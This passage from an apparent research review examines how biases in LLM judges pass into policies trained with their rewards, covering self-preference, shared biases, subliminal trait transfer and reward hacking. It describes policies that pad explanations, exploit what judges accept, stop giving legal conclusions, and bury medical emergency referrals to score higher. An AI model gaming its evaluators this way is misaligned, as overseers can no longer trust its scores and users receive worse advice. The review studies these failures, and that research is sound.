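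The gold judge gave higher scores to policies trained with judges that reasoned at greater length. Judges that imitated the gold judge's brief reasoning, which averaged 43 tokens, were easier to exploit than those that imitated its full reasoning, which averaged 982. This does not show that longer reasoning improved the answers, because a policy could mislead the gold judge. One possible explanation for the whole pattern is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning copies its weaknesses along with its skill, so the policy can find those weaknesses without training against the gold judge. A closer copy would remove the small judge's own errors but pass on the gold judge's, much as a better fit to biased labels passes on their bias.

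### Judges that vote

If one judge favours confident answers and another favours cautious ones, averaging their scores should help. Write each judge's score as

score = quality + bias shared by all judges + the judge's own bias + random error

Averaging several judges' scores reduces random error, and it reduces the judges' individual biases if these point in different directions. A bias that all the judges share stays the same however many are averaged. Suppose one judge adds 0.4 for length and another subtracts 0.4, while both add 0.3 for confidence. Their average has no length bias but still adds 0.3 for confidence.

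Language models share a good deal. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer to each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 people. The correlation between two judges' errors averaged 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes:

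effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

For nine judges the result is 2.2, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items, compared with 71.8 per cent for its best member. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 per cent. On a second set of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 points. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

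Choosing judges from different companies only partly reduces the errors they share. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. The 21 configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, though this panel still outperformed each of its members. Both studies tested judges on fixed items and did not use them to train a policy.

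In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington, Darrell and Bai (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions with rubrics, trying several ways of combining two judges' ratings, and tested it on HealthBench. A separate study of LLM judges' preferences for long answers has the same main title.

| Judge or judges used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.257 |
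| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, average without strong disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, without strong disagreements | 0.364 |

A plain average of the two judges did better than one and worse than the other. Most of the improvement came from ignoring answers on which the judges' ratings differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale. The method gives each of these answers the average reward of its group, so the answer's advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from it. Confidence weighting, which gives a judge more influence when it puts most of its probability on a single rating, did worse on its own than either judge.

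The result is promising but fragile. GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the grader of the test. When a model from another family regraded the answers, the best combination still came first, with 0.355 against 0.332 for the best single judge. The score of the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone fell from 0.339 to 0.308, which suggests that part of its original score came from matching its training judge's preferences. The result also depended heavily on the cut-off for disagreement. For the Gemini and DeepSeek pair, on a smaller set of 1,000 questions, ignoring 5 per cent of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but ignoring 9 per cent lowered it to 0.301 and ignoring 14 per cent to 0.251. In science, the best combination scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference too small to be reliable over five training runs.

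Ignoring disagreements cannot remove a bias that both judges share, because it causes no disagreement. Length may be one such bias. On the smaller question set, the untrained model's answers averaged 1,610 characters. Training with any one of four judges raised the average to between 3,016 and 4,742 characters, and the longest answers came from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. Some of the extra text may have been useful, but a panel drawn from these judges would probably do little to counter the trend. The Berkeley researchers acknowledge that their method leaves shared biases in place and could also discard cases in which only one judge detects a safety problem.

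### Which errors accuracy removes

An accuracy score counts every error equally, but some errors affect a policy more than others. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) showed this with a task whose correct reward could be computed exactly. To explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, the policy named the features of the request that determined the decision. Training with the exact reward raised the policy's true score from 0.731 to 0.871, averaged over two runs. Arunkumar and colleagues also trained the policy with faulty checkers and measured how often each checker preferred the worse of two explanations.

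One faulty checker gave full credit whenever the named features were enough to settle the decision, even if the policy had added irrelevant ones. It misranked 21 per cent of pairs, and the policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features where three mattered. The faulty checker's score rose to 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Another checker did not distinguish between certain related features, but it misranked only 3 per cent of pairs, and policies trained with it reached true scores of 0.844 and 0.806. Random errors weakened the training signal but did not teach the policy to exploit the checker. At the same misranking rate, checkers that were too generous did 2.3 times as much damage as those that were too strict. The amount of damage varied when Arunkumar and colleagues changed the model and software, but the checker that ignored padding did harm in all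 ten repeat runs.

A more accurate judge should therefore remove misreadings, such as giving credit for half of a two-part criterion. Greater accuracy helps most where the judge gives too much credit for something that the policy can easily do more of. But Gupta and Joshi cite a judge, working without reference answers, that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model and only 17 per cent from a stronger one. A judge may likewise become less accurate as the policy improves in training.

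Making a judge more accurate does not add a criterion missing from its rubric or correct a label that records fame instead of merit. In both cases the judge is already doing its task correctly, and further improvement only makes it do that task more consistently. Accuracy scores also won't reveal a bias that the training judge shares with the reference judge, because the biased verdict matches the reference and is scored as correct. Developers can retrain a judge against a bias they have identified, but comparing judges would not identify these biases.

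Reducing random error can strengthen the effect of a remaining bias. Suppose a judge scores eight equally good answers with a random error of standard deviation 0.2 and adds 0.02 to the confident ones. The bonus is a tenth of that standard deviation. Averaging the scores of four judges with independent random errors and the same bonus halves the standard deviation to 0.1, so the bonus becomes a fifth of it. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, the bonus then pushes the policy towards confidence about twice as hard.

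## Whether a judge passes on traits of its own

A judge starts out as a general language model, so it has preferences before it sees any expert's decision. Some come from pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, and a prompt can add others. Fitting the judge to citations or clinical ratings changes only the preferences that the labels relate to. If the remaining preferences pass into the policy, a developer with perfectly clean labels would still be training on a biased reward.

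### Values from pretraining

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They had the models score a list of words as answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Psychologists had already sorted the words into agency, which covers individual achievement (freedom, success, ability), and communion, which covers relationships (love, family, friendship). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. In an earlier test, two reward models from one developer, trained on the same preference data, had given their top scores to "Freedom" (Llama) and to variants of "Love"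 (Gemma).

The underlying language models show the same difference in the probabilities they assign to these words before any fine-tuning. To test whether preference data would erase it, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 pairs of answers, the gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Training on roughly 100,000 pairs removed most of it, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after that many. Another team's models kept a clear gap after more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves the original model's abilities.

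Tong and colleagues' citation pairs outnumber all of these, but other sets of expert labels, such as Gu and colleagues' ratings, are far smaller. The labels may also have little to do with values like these, and then even a large set would not train them out of the judge. Christian and colleagues mostly scored single words and did not train a policy, so the effect on longer answers is unknown.

A judge's beliefs can also affect its scores. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models rate the persuasiveness of 27,756 arguments. A bare assertion that matched what a model had learned in training scored 6 or 7 out of 7, higher than a well-made argument for the opposite view, even when the model was told to rate only the rhetoric. In 88 per cent of the failures, the model identified the argument as weak but still gave it a high score. Zahraei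 and colleagues reproduced the bias by fine-tuning on a fictional character, which is good evidence that training causes it. They also found the bias in essay scoring and debate judging.

### Preference for the judge's own model family

A judge from a strong model family will often choose that family's answers because they are better, which makes favouritism hard to measure. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) therefore kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. Judges from four open model families compared answers from all four families, but no judge compared answers it had written itself. Yi's answers won 49.7 per cent of their comparisons under the Yi judge and 42.1 per cent under the other three judges, counting ties as half. All four families did better under their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. This advantage did not shrink when Awuni and colleagues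 controlled for length or for human ratings of quality.

Much of the advantage seems to come from familiarity. On average, a judge assigned each token of its own family's text about twice the probability it assigned to tokens from other families. Adjusting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, but this correlation can't establish that familiarity is the cause.

Scoring against a rubric doesn't eliminate the preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measure it as

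self-preference = (share of the judge's own failures that it passes) / (share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

A value of 1 means no favouritism. On programming tasks, where unit tests settled the correct verdict, GPT-5 scored about 20, although it was also the most accurate judge, with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct. Its few mistakes were heavily concentrated on its own work. On medical conversations from HealthBench, where a panel's majority vote was taken as the correct verdict, GPT-5 scored 1.5 and gave its own answers a bonus of nearly 5 points out of 100. That bonus is more than half the largest gain Mahmoud and colleagues' medical policy made on HealthBench under the weak judge, so a reference judge from the policy's own family could noticeably distort the apparent result of training. On an instruction-following test, a majority vote of five judges reduced self-preference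 but did not remove it.

LLM judges differ in whether they favour their own answers. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had rated almost equal. They counted how often each judge chose its own answer in both orders of presentation, and compared this with how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3 per cent of the time, against a baseline of 42.2 per cent. More capable models were not reliably less biased.

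None of these studies trained a policy. In GRPO, an equal bonus for everything the policy writes would cancel out, but some answers are more familiar to the judge than others. A judge that favours predictable text would give higher rewards to the answers most like its own writing, which could gradually shift the policy towards that style. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they have not tested this.

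### Traits hidden in the scores

A policy may pick up only part of a visible bias in its judge. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) gave a reward model a preference for a particular kind of response, triggered by marked documents, and then used it to train a policy. The policy showed about 17 to 23 per cent of the bias measured in the reward model. The paper attributes the reduction to the KL penalty, so the proportion would probably change with the strength of optimisation.

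A trait can also pass between models through unrelated text, which researchers call subliminal learning. In the original experiments, a model prompted to love a certain animal wrote lists of numbers, and a second model fine-tuned on those lists came to prefer the same animal. The effect is unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) found meaningful transfer from a prompted model in only one of the four models tested.

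*Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) put the bias in the model that judged the data instead of the model that wrote it. A neutral 7-billion-parameter model wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A copy of the model, prompted to love a particular animal, then picked the list whose probability the animal prompt raised most and the one whose probability it raised least. Training the neutral model to prefer the first list to the second made it more likely to name the judge's animal as its favourite, and reversing the labels made it less likely. The effect was weakest for pandas. But the labels came from a fixed set of lists, and subtracting each list's probability under a neutral prompt had removed nearly everything except the trait from the judge's scores.

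### Kim and Choi's experiment

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a judge passes on a hidden trait in ordinary GRPO, where the policy learns from its own outputs and the judge's full score. The policies were a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion. In the main experiment, the judge was a copy of the policy's starting model, which they made to favour one animal either with a prompt ("You love elephants") or by fine-tuning it on 400 examples of the preference. The policy wrote lists of invented words or of numbers such as 4.17, under rules that excluded the animals' names. The reward for each list was the log-probability the judge assigned to it.

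To separate the trait from the other effects of training, Kim and Choi worked with pairs of runs:

1. They train two copies of the policy from the same starting weights and prompts for 80 steps. One copy's judge favours elephants, for example, and the other's favours tigers.
2. Before and after training, they measure each copy's preference margin, B. This is the log-probability of "elephant" minus that of "tiger", averaged over 40 questions about favourite animals.
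3. They calculate S = ½ × (change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge).
4. They repeat the procedure with 8 to 28 pairs of runs.

Kim and Choi count a positive S as transfer, whether or not the policy's answers change. In one set of eight pairs, B fell by 0.59 under a judge that favoured sloths and by 0.77 under one that favoured lemurs. Both policies moved towards lemurs, but the one with the sloth judge moved less, so S was +0.09. Someone who saw only the run with the sloth judge would have concluded that the policy was turning away from sloths.

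The experiment had 48 combinations of two policies, two ways of making the judge, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. Kim and Choi excluded two because too few of the starting model's lists followed the rules. They established transfer in 17 of the other 46 at a 5 per cent false-discovery rate, so about one of the 17 could be a false alarm. They also count an eighteenth, which narrowly missed this threshold. In all 18, the policy moved in the judge's direction, and six of the 18 used only numbers. Ten passed a stricter correction, which allows for any dependence between the tests, at a 10 per cent rate. Kim and Choi did not establish an effect in the other 28 combinations, though a small one may exist.

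### Four stages from judge to answer

For the first training step, Kim and Choi derive an approximation:

change in S ≈ learning rate × sum over all lists of (d × k)

For each list, d is half the difference between the two judges' advantages, and k measures how much more probable the list becomes as the policy shifts towards the first animal. A list therefore pushes the policy towards elephants if the elephant judge ranks it higher than the other judge does and a version of the policy with a slightly stronger preference for elephants would be more likely to write it. Kim and Choi use this to divide the process into four stages: emission, absorption, transfer and behaviour.

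Emission is the effect of the judge's animal on its scores. With invented words, the judges favoured strings that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, naming an animal in the prompt made the judge favour larger or smaller numbers, regardless of the animal's size. Most of these number preferences remained when "You love" was changed to "You hate", which means that much of the effect comes simply from naming the animal. In training, the "You love" prompt produced transfer in five of six combinations, the "You hate" prompt in three and a neutral mention in two.

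Absorption requires that the lists the judge favours also move this particular policy towards the judge's animal. Kim and Choi measure this before training as the correlation between d and k. For the combination of the Llama policy, number lists, a prompted judge, and elephants against tigers, the correlation was −0.42. As expected, the policy moved away from the judge's animal, but not consistently enough to establish a reversal. Across 35 combinations, S had a correlation of 0.49 with absorption averaged over several versions of each judge.

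Transfer depends on the effect accumulating over all 80 steps, while the policy is changing. Shrews against cuttlefish, with the same policy and kind of judge, had the highest absorption of any combination at the start (+0.42), but transfer was not established. For warblers against slugs, absorption was close to zero at the start and developed during training, and transfer followed.

At the behaviour stage, the change in probabilities has to affect what the policy says. Under prompted judges with number lists, the Llama policy showed twice as much transfer for sloths against lemurs as for warblers against slugs, but its choice of animal changed only for warblers against slugs. When the policy answers directly, it uses the capitalised singular form of the name, and the shift had reached that form for warblers and slugs but not for sloths and lemurs.

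### The part of the reward responsible

The approximation alone doesn't show that the difference between the judges causes the transfer. Kim and Choi therefore had both judges score every list and split the result in two:

reward = average of the two scores + α × ½ × (own judge's score − other judge's score)

Suppose the sloth judge gives a list −40 and the lemur judge gives it −42. With α = 1, each run receives its own judge's score, and with α = 0, both receive the average, −41. Kim and Choi tested this in two combinations, with eight pairs of runs in each. Setting α to 0 lowered S by 0.107 in one combination and 0.084 in the other, which removed the transfer. The policies still changed as much overall and followed the list rules as well as they did with α = 1. The difference between the judges' scores, which this setting removed, accounted for only a few per cent of the variance in the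 reward. Replacing the eight scores in each group with fixed values in the same order did not detectably change the transfer, so the ranking alone can pass on the trait.

### The size of the effect

An S of 0.035 means the ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names differs by about 7 per cent between the paired policies, since e^(2 × 0.035) is 1.07. In the 18 established combinations, S ranged from about 0.01 to 0.08, which corresponds to a difference of roughly 2 to 18 per cent. When Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 combinations, the choice of animal moved in the judge's direction in only two, by less than one percentage point on the same half-difference scale. Neither result is statistically significant after correction for 12 tests.

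The effect also depended on the judge and the policy being the same model. Kim and Choi replaced the judge with the small model from the other family, and in further runs with 8-billion-parameter models from both families. The new judges' scores still carried a trace of the animal, but it appeared on different lists and correlated at most 0.12 with the trace from the policy's own model. No combination with a judge from the other family showed established transfer, nor did any of 16 tests with the larger judges. Some weak transfer may remain where two judges respond to the same cue. In the Qwen runs with invented words, for example, combinations with higher absorption under the Llama judge also tended to have a higher S, probably because both models respond to the letters in the animals' names.

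### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with traits that might worry a developer. One judge's prompt expressed a love of being rude, harsh or persuasive, and the paired judge's prompt expressed a love of being polite, gentle or neutral. The policy still wrote only invented words or numbers. Afterwards, Kim and Choi measured how likely the policy was to describe its own manner in those terms. The table shows the mean transfer at the end of training divided by its standard deviation across 40 pairs of runs. An asterisk marks established results, and a minus sign means that the policy moved away from the judge's trait.

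| Policy and lists | Rude or polite | Harsh or gentle | Persuasive or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, invented words | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.10 |
| Llama, numbers | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.51* |
| Qwen, invented words | +0.20 | +0.95* | +0.42* |
| Qwen, numbers | −0.57* | +0.62* | −0.41* |

These figures measure how consistent the effect was across runs, not how large it was. Four of the six established results were in the judge's direction, and two were in the opposite direction. A seventh combination, Qwen with invented words and the rude judge, showed transfer partway through training that faded by the end. Absorption, measured beforehand, helped predict these outcomes. The three combinations with the lowest absorption showed no transfer at any point, and the other nine all began to move in the direction it indicated.

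The policy's answers about itself changed very little. Kim and Choi used the probabilities to calculate which of the two descriptions the policy would choose. This choice moved with the judge in three combinations, all with Qwen, by at most one percentage point. In one of them, the rude judge with number lists, the main measure of transfer had moved in the opposite direction, so it is hard to interpret the change as the policy acquiring the judge's disposition. Kim and Choi describe the results as a safety risk in standard GRPO, but they did not test whether the policy became ruder or harsher in ordinary conversation.

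### Large models and professional tasks

Kim and Choi's results show that a judge can pass on a trait through its scores even when no reader could find that trait in the policy's training text. The results give little reason to expect a large effect in a medical or legal system. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge was larger than the policy or came from another model family, and developers often use such judges. The risk is higher when the judge is fine-tuned from the policy's own starting model.

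Whether a trait passes on also depends on the kind of score. Kim and Choi's judges gave an exact log-probability for every list, so even a tiny preference could change the ranking. A judge that grades answers from 0 to 9, or decides whether each rubric item is met, would turn many such differences into ties. Magistrali and colleagues ran only a preliminary test of judges that write out a verdict. Real differences in quality don't necessarily keep a hidden trait from passing, however. In Kim and Choi's runs, the trait got through even though the part of the score that both judges shared was one to two orders of magnitude larger than the trait's part.

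The effect could also grow or fade in larger models or over longer training, since Kim and Choi stopped after 80 steps.

For professional work, the visible preferences that judges inherit from pretraining are probably the greater concern. A judge can act on them whenever the policy's answers differ in tone or emphasis, whether or not its weights happen to match the policy's. For example, a medical judge that favours communion might score a reassuring reply above an equally sound one that stresses the patient's own choices. Researchers could test this by fitting two judges to the same clinicians' ratings, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, and training identical policies with each. If the policies then differed consistently in the values their advice expressed, the difference would have to come from the judges' underlying models, because the clinicians' ratings would be the same.

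## What biased judging does to reasoning in expert fields

A judge that favours a reassuring tone might only teach a medical policy to sound kinder, or it might also change what the policy advises. In expert work, a biased judge could affect the style of a policy's answers, how readily it commits to a conclusion, how accurate its statements are, and the hidden reasoning it writes before answering. Researchers have seen each kind of change in trained policies, but the evidence is uneven. The study of commitment used a hand-made reward, and the study of hidden reasoning used a general assistant, not an expert system. For law, researchers can only infer the effect of a learned judge from tests of judges.

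### The cost of a favoured style

A judge's bias toward certain phrases can limit how much the rest of the answer improves during training. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with planted biases, training without a bonus improved their medical policy's HealthBench score by 4.6 points. A bonus for particular words cut that gain to 1.6 points, and a bonus for blessing phrases cut it to 0.4. The gains probably shrank because a half-point bonus let a weaker answer with the favoured feature outrank a better one without it.

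In instruction following, training with the bonuses also left the policy worse than it was before training. Its score on a strict test was 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without a bonus. The score fell to 27.3 with a bonus for either particular words or a format, and to 23.7 with a bonus for self-praise. But on a general chat test, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model is biased toward some of the same features the policies had learned to produce.

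### Legal answers without a conclusion

Legal writing has surface features that a program can easily count. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO to produce more of them:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal terms + 0.3 × length

The study measured each quantity in standard deviations from the starting model's average and capped it at three. Because the reward was a hand-made formula, the results show what a preference for lawyerly text can do to a policy, but they are not evidence that learned judges have this preference or pass it on.

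The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning problems. The tasks cover subjects such as hearsay and contract clauses. Sahoo and Shenk prompted the policy to end its reply with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". They trained it on 476 questions and tested it on 320 others.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, as a share of all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
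| Replies with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy when the policy gave an answer | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |

Accuracy collapsed because the policy now almost never gave an answer. The answers it did give were right more often than before, but they are weak evidence that its legal reasoning survived. There were only about 35 of them, and the 95 per cent interval for their accuracy runs from 49 to 79 per cent, so the policy may have been guessing. On a separate set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right.

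It is also unclear whether the policy learned to avoid committing itself or the length limit cut off its answers, though the client gets no answer either way. Sahoo and Shenk limited replies to 256 tokens, and the answer had to come last. The average reply grew from 136 tokens near the start of training to about 250 in the second half, and the formula kept rewarding extra length up to about 308 words, more than the limit allowed. Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that never answering is an optimal strategy for this reward. But the reward doesn't depend on whether a reply gives an answer, so an equally long and lawyerly reply that ended in one would score just as well if it fitted. A new test with a higher limit would distinguish between the two explanations.

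The study also does not establish whether the citations are accurate. On the smaller set of questions, a program found 12 case names in the trained policy's replies, five of them "Boxx v. Long". Another was "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the well-known American case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. All 12 passed an automatic check of their form. The program shortens some names, so Sahoo and Shenk do not claim that any were invented, which would require searching a case database.

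The scores show that a reward for style can outweigh an incentive to be correct. A bare "Answer: Yes" scored about −1.1, while the trained policy's replies averaged about 1.0. A separate reward for correctness would therefore have to be worth more than two points for a short, correct answer to compete with a long reply that reached no conclusion.

### Where legal judges err

A learned judge would probably have subtler preferences than this formula. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law. Annotators with legal training wrote a rubric for each question, an automatic scorer identified the better answer, and a person confirmed the choice. The table shows how often three language models picked the better answer. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

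| Type of task | Claude Opus 4.7 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) | LegalOne-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling and applying legal rules | 91.8 | 93.0 | 83.5 |
| Extracting information from documents | 81.4 | 78.7 | 65.8 |
| Analysing facts and evidence | 87.0 | 88.1 | 80.1 |
| Predicting judgments and sentences | 87.5 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| Drafting legal documents | 82.7 | 81.9 | 54.8 |
| All tasks | 86.9 | 83.7 | 74.7 |

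Judges tended to do worst at extraction and drafting. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, performed close to chance on drafting, and across all tasks it did slightly worse than a general model of the same size, which scored 75.7 per cent. Knowing the law evidently does not make a model good at comparing legal answers. A policy trained to draft indictments or pleadings would therefore get some of the least reliable scores, on work where presentation can easily influence the judge.

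Giving the judge a reference answer raised Claude Opus 4.7's overall accuracy from 86.9 to 91.8 per cent and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 77.8 to 86.1 per cent. On drafting, however, two of the five judges tested with reference answers became less accurate, perhaps because a pleading can be sound without resembling the reference answer.

These percentages don't show whether the judges' errors favor certain kinds of answers. The better answers were also a third longer than the worse ones on average, so a judge that favored longer answers would seem to have more legal skill than it did. Huang and colleagues had ten judges each pick the best of four answers by a small model, without training a policy. The strongest judge's choices raised the model's score on two legal tests from 51.0 to 54.3, while the weakest judge's choices left it at 50.9. The judges ranked in almost the same order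 here as on the benchmark, but that may not hold in reinforcement learning, where Liu and colleagues found fixed tests a poor guide.

A good legal adviser also declines to answer when the documents do not settle the question. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges recognise this, using a different benchmark also called LegalRewardBench. They took 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and supplied passages that either included or omitted the one containing the answer. When that passage was missing, they counted a reply that declined to answer as better than one that tried to answer.

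Length makes such tests hard to interpret. Many of the judges scored a reply by its log-probability. Each additional token lowers the total, so a judge that uses the total tends to favour short replies. Refusals are often shorter than unsupported answers, so a judge that appears to favour caution may only be favouring brevity. Franzone and colleagues found that length also interfered with training a judge. An 8-billion-parameter model picked the better reply in 59.3 per cent of pairs before training, 61.9 per cent after training on the original pairs, and 81.8 per cent after training on pairs rewritten to have similar lengths.

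The same model was strongly biased towards "Yes" on questions about American housing law. Before training, it preferred "Yes" for every question where that was correct and for 99.7 per cent of those where "No" was correct. A policy rewarded by this judge would probably learn to commit to "Yes" without reasoning about the statute. This is an inference, because Franzone and colleagues tested only the judges. They also used language models to label the replies and did not have lawyers check the labels.

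### Medical answers that cover more and advise worse

The evidence is stronger for medicine, where researchers have trained policies with language models as judges and then examined the policies' advice. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a medical policy's factual correctness declined as its answers grew longer. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines whether such a policy still gets the main decision right. The experiment used GRPO to train policies with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A judge checked each rubric item, and the reward was the weighted sum of the results.

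Two tests based on HealthBench then measured the policies' coverage and appropriateness. The coverage test used detailed criteria for each case, much like those in the training rubrics. The appropriateness test used criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the reply clearly states an emergency referral. The smaller policy's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the medical training, most of the fall came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

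The trained policy's answers were four times as long as the starting model's. In one emergency, the advice to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the policy's answer was about 10,900 characters long and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in text.

The policies kept most of their medical knowledge. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice examination questions, the smaller policy's score fell from 65.2 to 62.6 and the larger one's from 69.0 to 68.9. The policies mainly got worse at using their knowledge when they had no list of options to choose from. This affects more than presentation, because a parent who doesn't reach the referral in an answer misses that advice.

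To find the cause, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward (points) |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, and removing the key advice lowered it by no more than that. A policy could drop the advice, mention one more relevant item and get a higher reward. When each rubric item earns separate credit, this can happen even if the judge assesses every item correctly.

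Further runs support this explanation. Halving the maximum length made answers 42 per cent shorter but left appropriateness at 27.1. Giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, without rewording the criteria, raised it to 34.9. The paper's full method, which also rewrites each group and adds conditions that cancel its credit, raised appropriateness to 36.8 and coverage to 35.0. The untrained model's appropriateness score was still far higher, at 54.1. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to what the rubrics left out. Both explanations may be right, since no criterion penalised the needless test.

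Some of the decline also reflects the judge's leniency. Before training, a judge from the same model family as the training judge passed answers that an independent judge failed on about a quarter of the physicians' criteria. After training, it did so on nearly half. The policy had apparently learned what judges from that family accept. Physicians wrote the criteria, but language models did the scoring, and no clinician compared the answers before and after training. Two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained medical model, but one did so in 66 per cent of pairs and the other in 94 per cent.

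With the same kind of reward, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The paper does not establish why writing improved, but suggests that policies trained on writing may work new material into the text instead of adding it at the end.

### Checking a diagnosis step by step

A diagnosis can be correct even though the reasoning behind it is unsound. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang et al., 2026) gives an example in which a chain of reasoning contains an invented laboratory result, relies on it in later steps and still reaches the right tumour diagnosis. A judge that looks only at the diagnosis would reward this. Process reward models instead score each step of the reasoning, and the paper introduces a benchmark to test them on medicine. The benchmark has 6,500 questions, each with a correct chain of reasoning and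 a version containing deliberate errors, and 86 physicians helped check the material.

Med-PRM-Reward v1.0, an existing medical judge of this kind, caught 83.8 per cent of the wrong steps in the flawed chains, but it also rejected about 60 per cent of the correct ones. It still accepted correct steps more often than wrong ones (39.9 per cent against 16.2 per cent). On Rad and colleagues' account, a policy could learn from such a judge, though slowly, if the mistaken rejections were random. If they mostly affected one kind of step, such as ruling out a rarer disease, the policy would learn to leave that step out. Nobody has trained a policy to find out which happens.

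Zheng and colleagues also trained their own judge on similar material, and it accepted 95.2 per cent of correct steps. It caught 97.5 per cent of altered numbers, but only 68.8 per cent of missed safety checks and 53.4 per cent of missing steps that later reasoning depended on. Omissions seem harder for a judge to detect than false statements. A policy trained with this judge would therefore lose reward more reliably for a wrong dose than for failing to ask about allergies.

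Even this judge chose answers poorly on its own. Zheng and colleagues sampled 64 chains of reasoning per examination question from each of three models. In five of six comparisons, the chain that the judge scored highest was correct less often than a simple majority vote (70.1 against 75.8 per cent for one model). Weighting the votes by the judge's scores improved accuracy in every comparison, by 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points. Because the researchers inserted the errors deliberately, the judge might perform differently on mistakes that models make on their own.

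### Reasoning the judge never sees

Many recent models write a long private chain of reasoning before they answer. If a judge sees only the answer, the reward affects the reasoning only through that answer. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental model for English and Indian languages that the company Gnani.AI trained this way. The judge had 26 billion parameters and beat a model nine times its size on a standard test of judges, but nobody had checked it against the preferences of Indian users.

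Because the judge could not see the reasoning, its length drifted during training. Raj and colleagues tried three ways of controlling it:

- A reward for the shortest reasoning cut its average length from 6,020 characters to zero. The judge's score went up.
- A target that discouraged both shorter and longer reasoning still cut the length by 60 per cent and cost more than 25 points on AIME, a demanding mathematics competition.
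- A penalty that applied only above a generous limit preserved the judge's score without drawing the policy towards an artificial length. They adopted this one.

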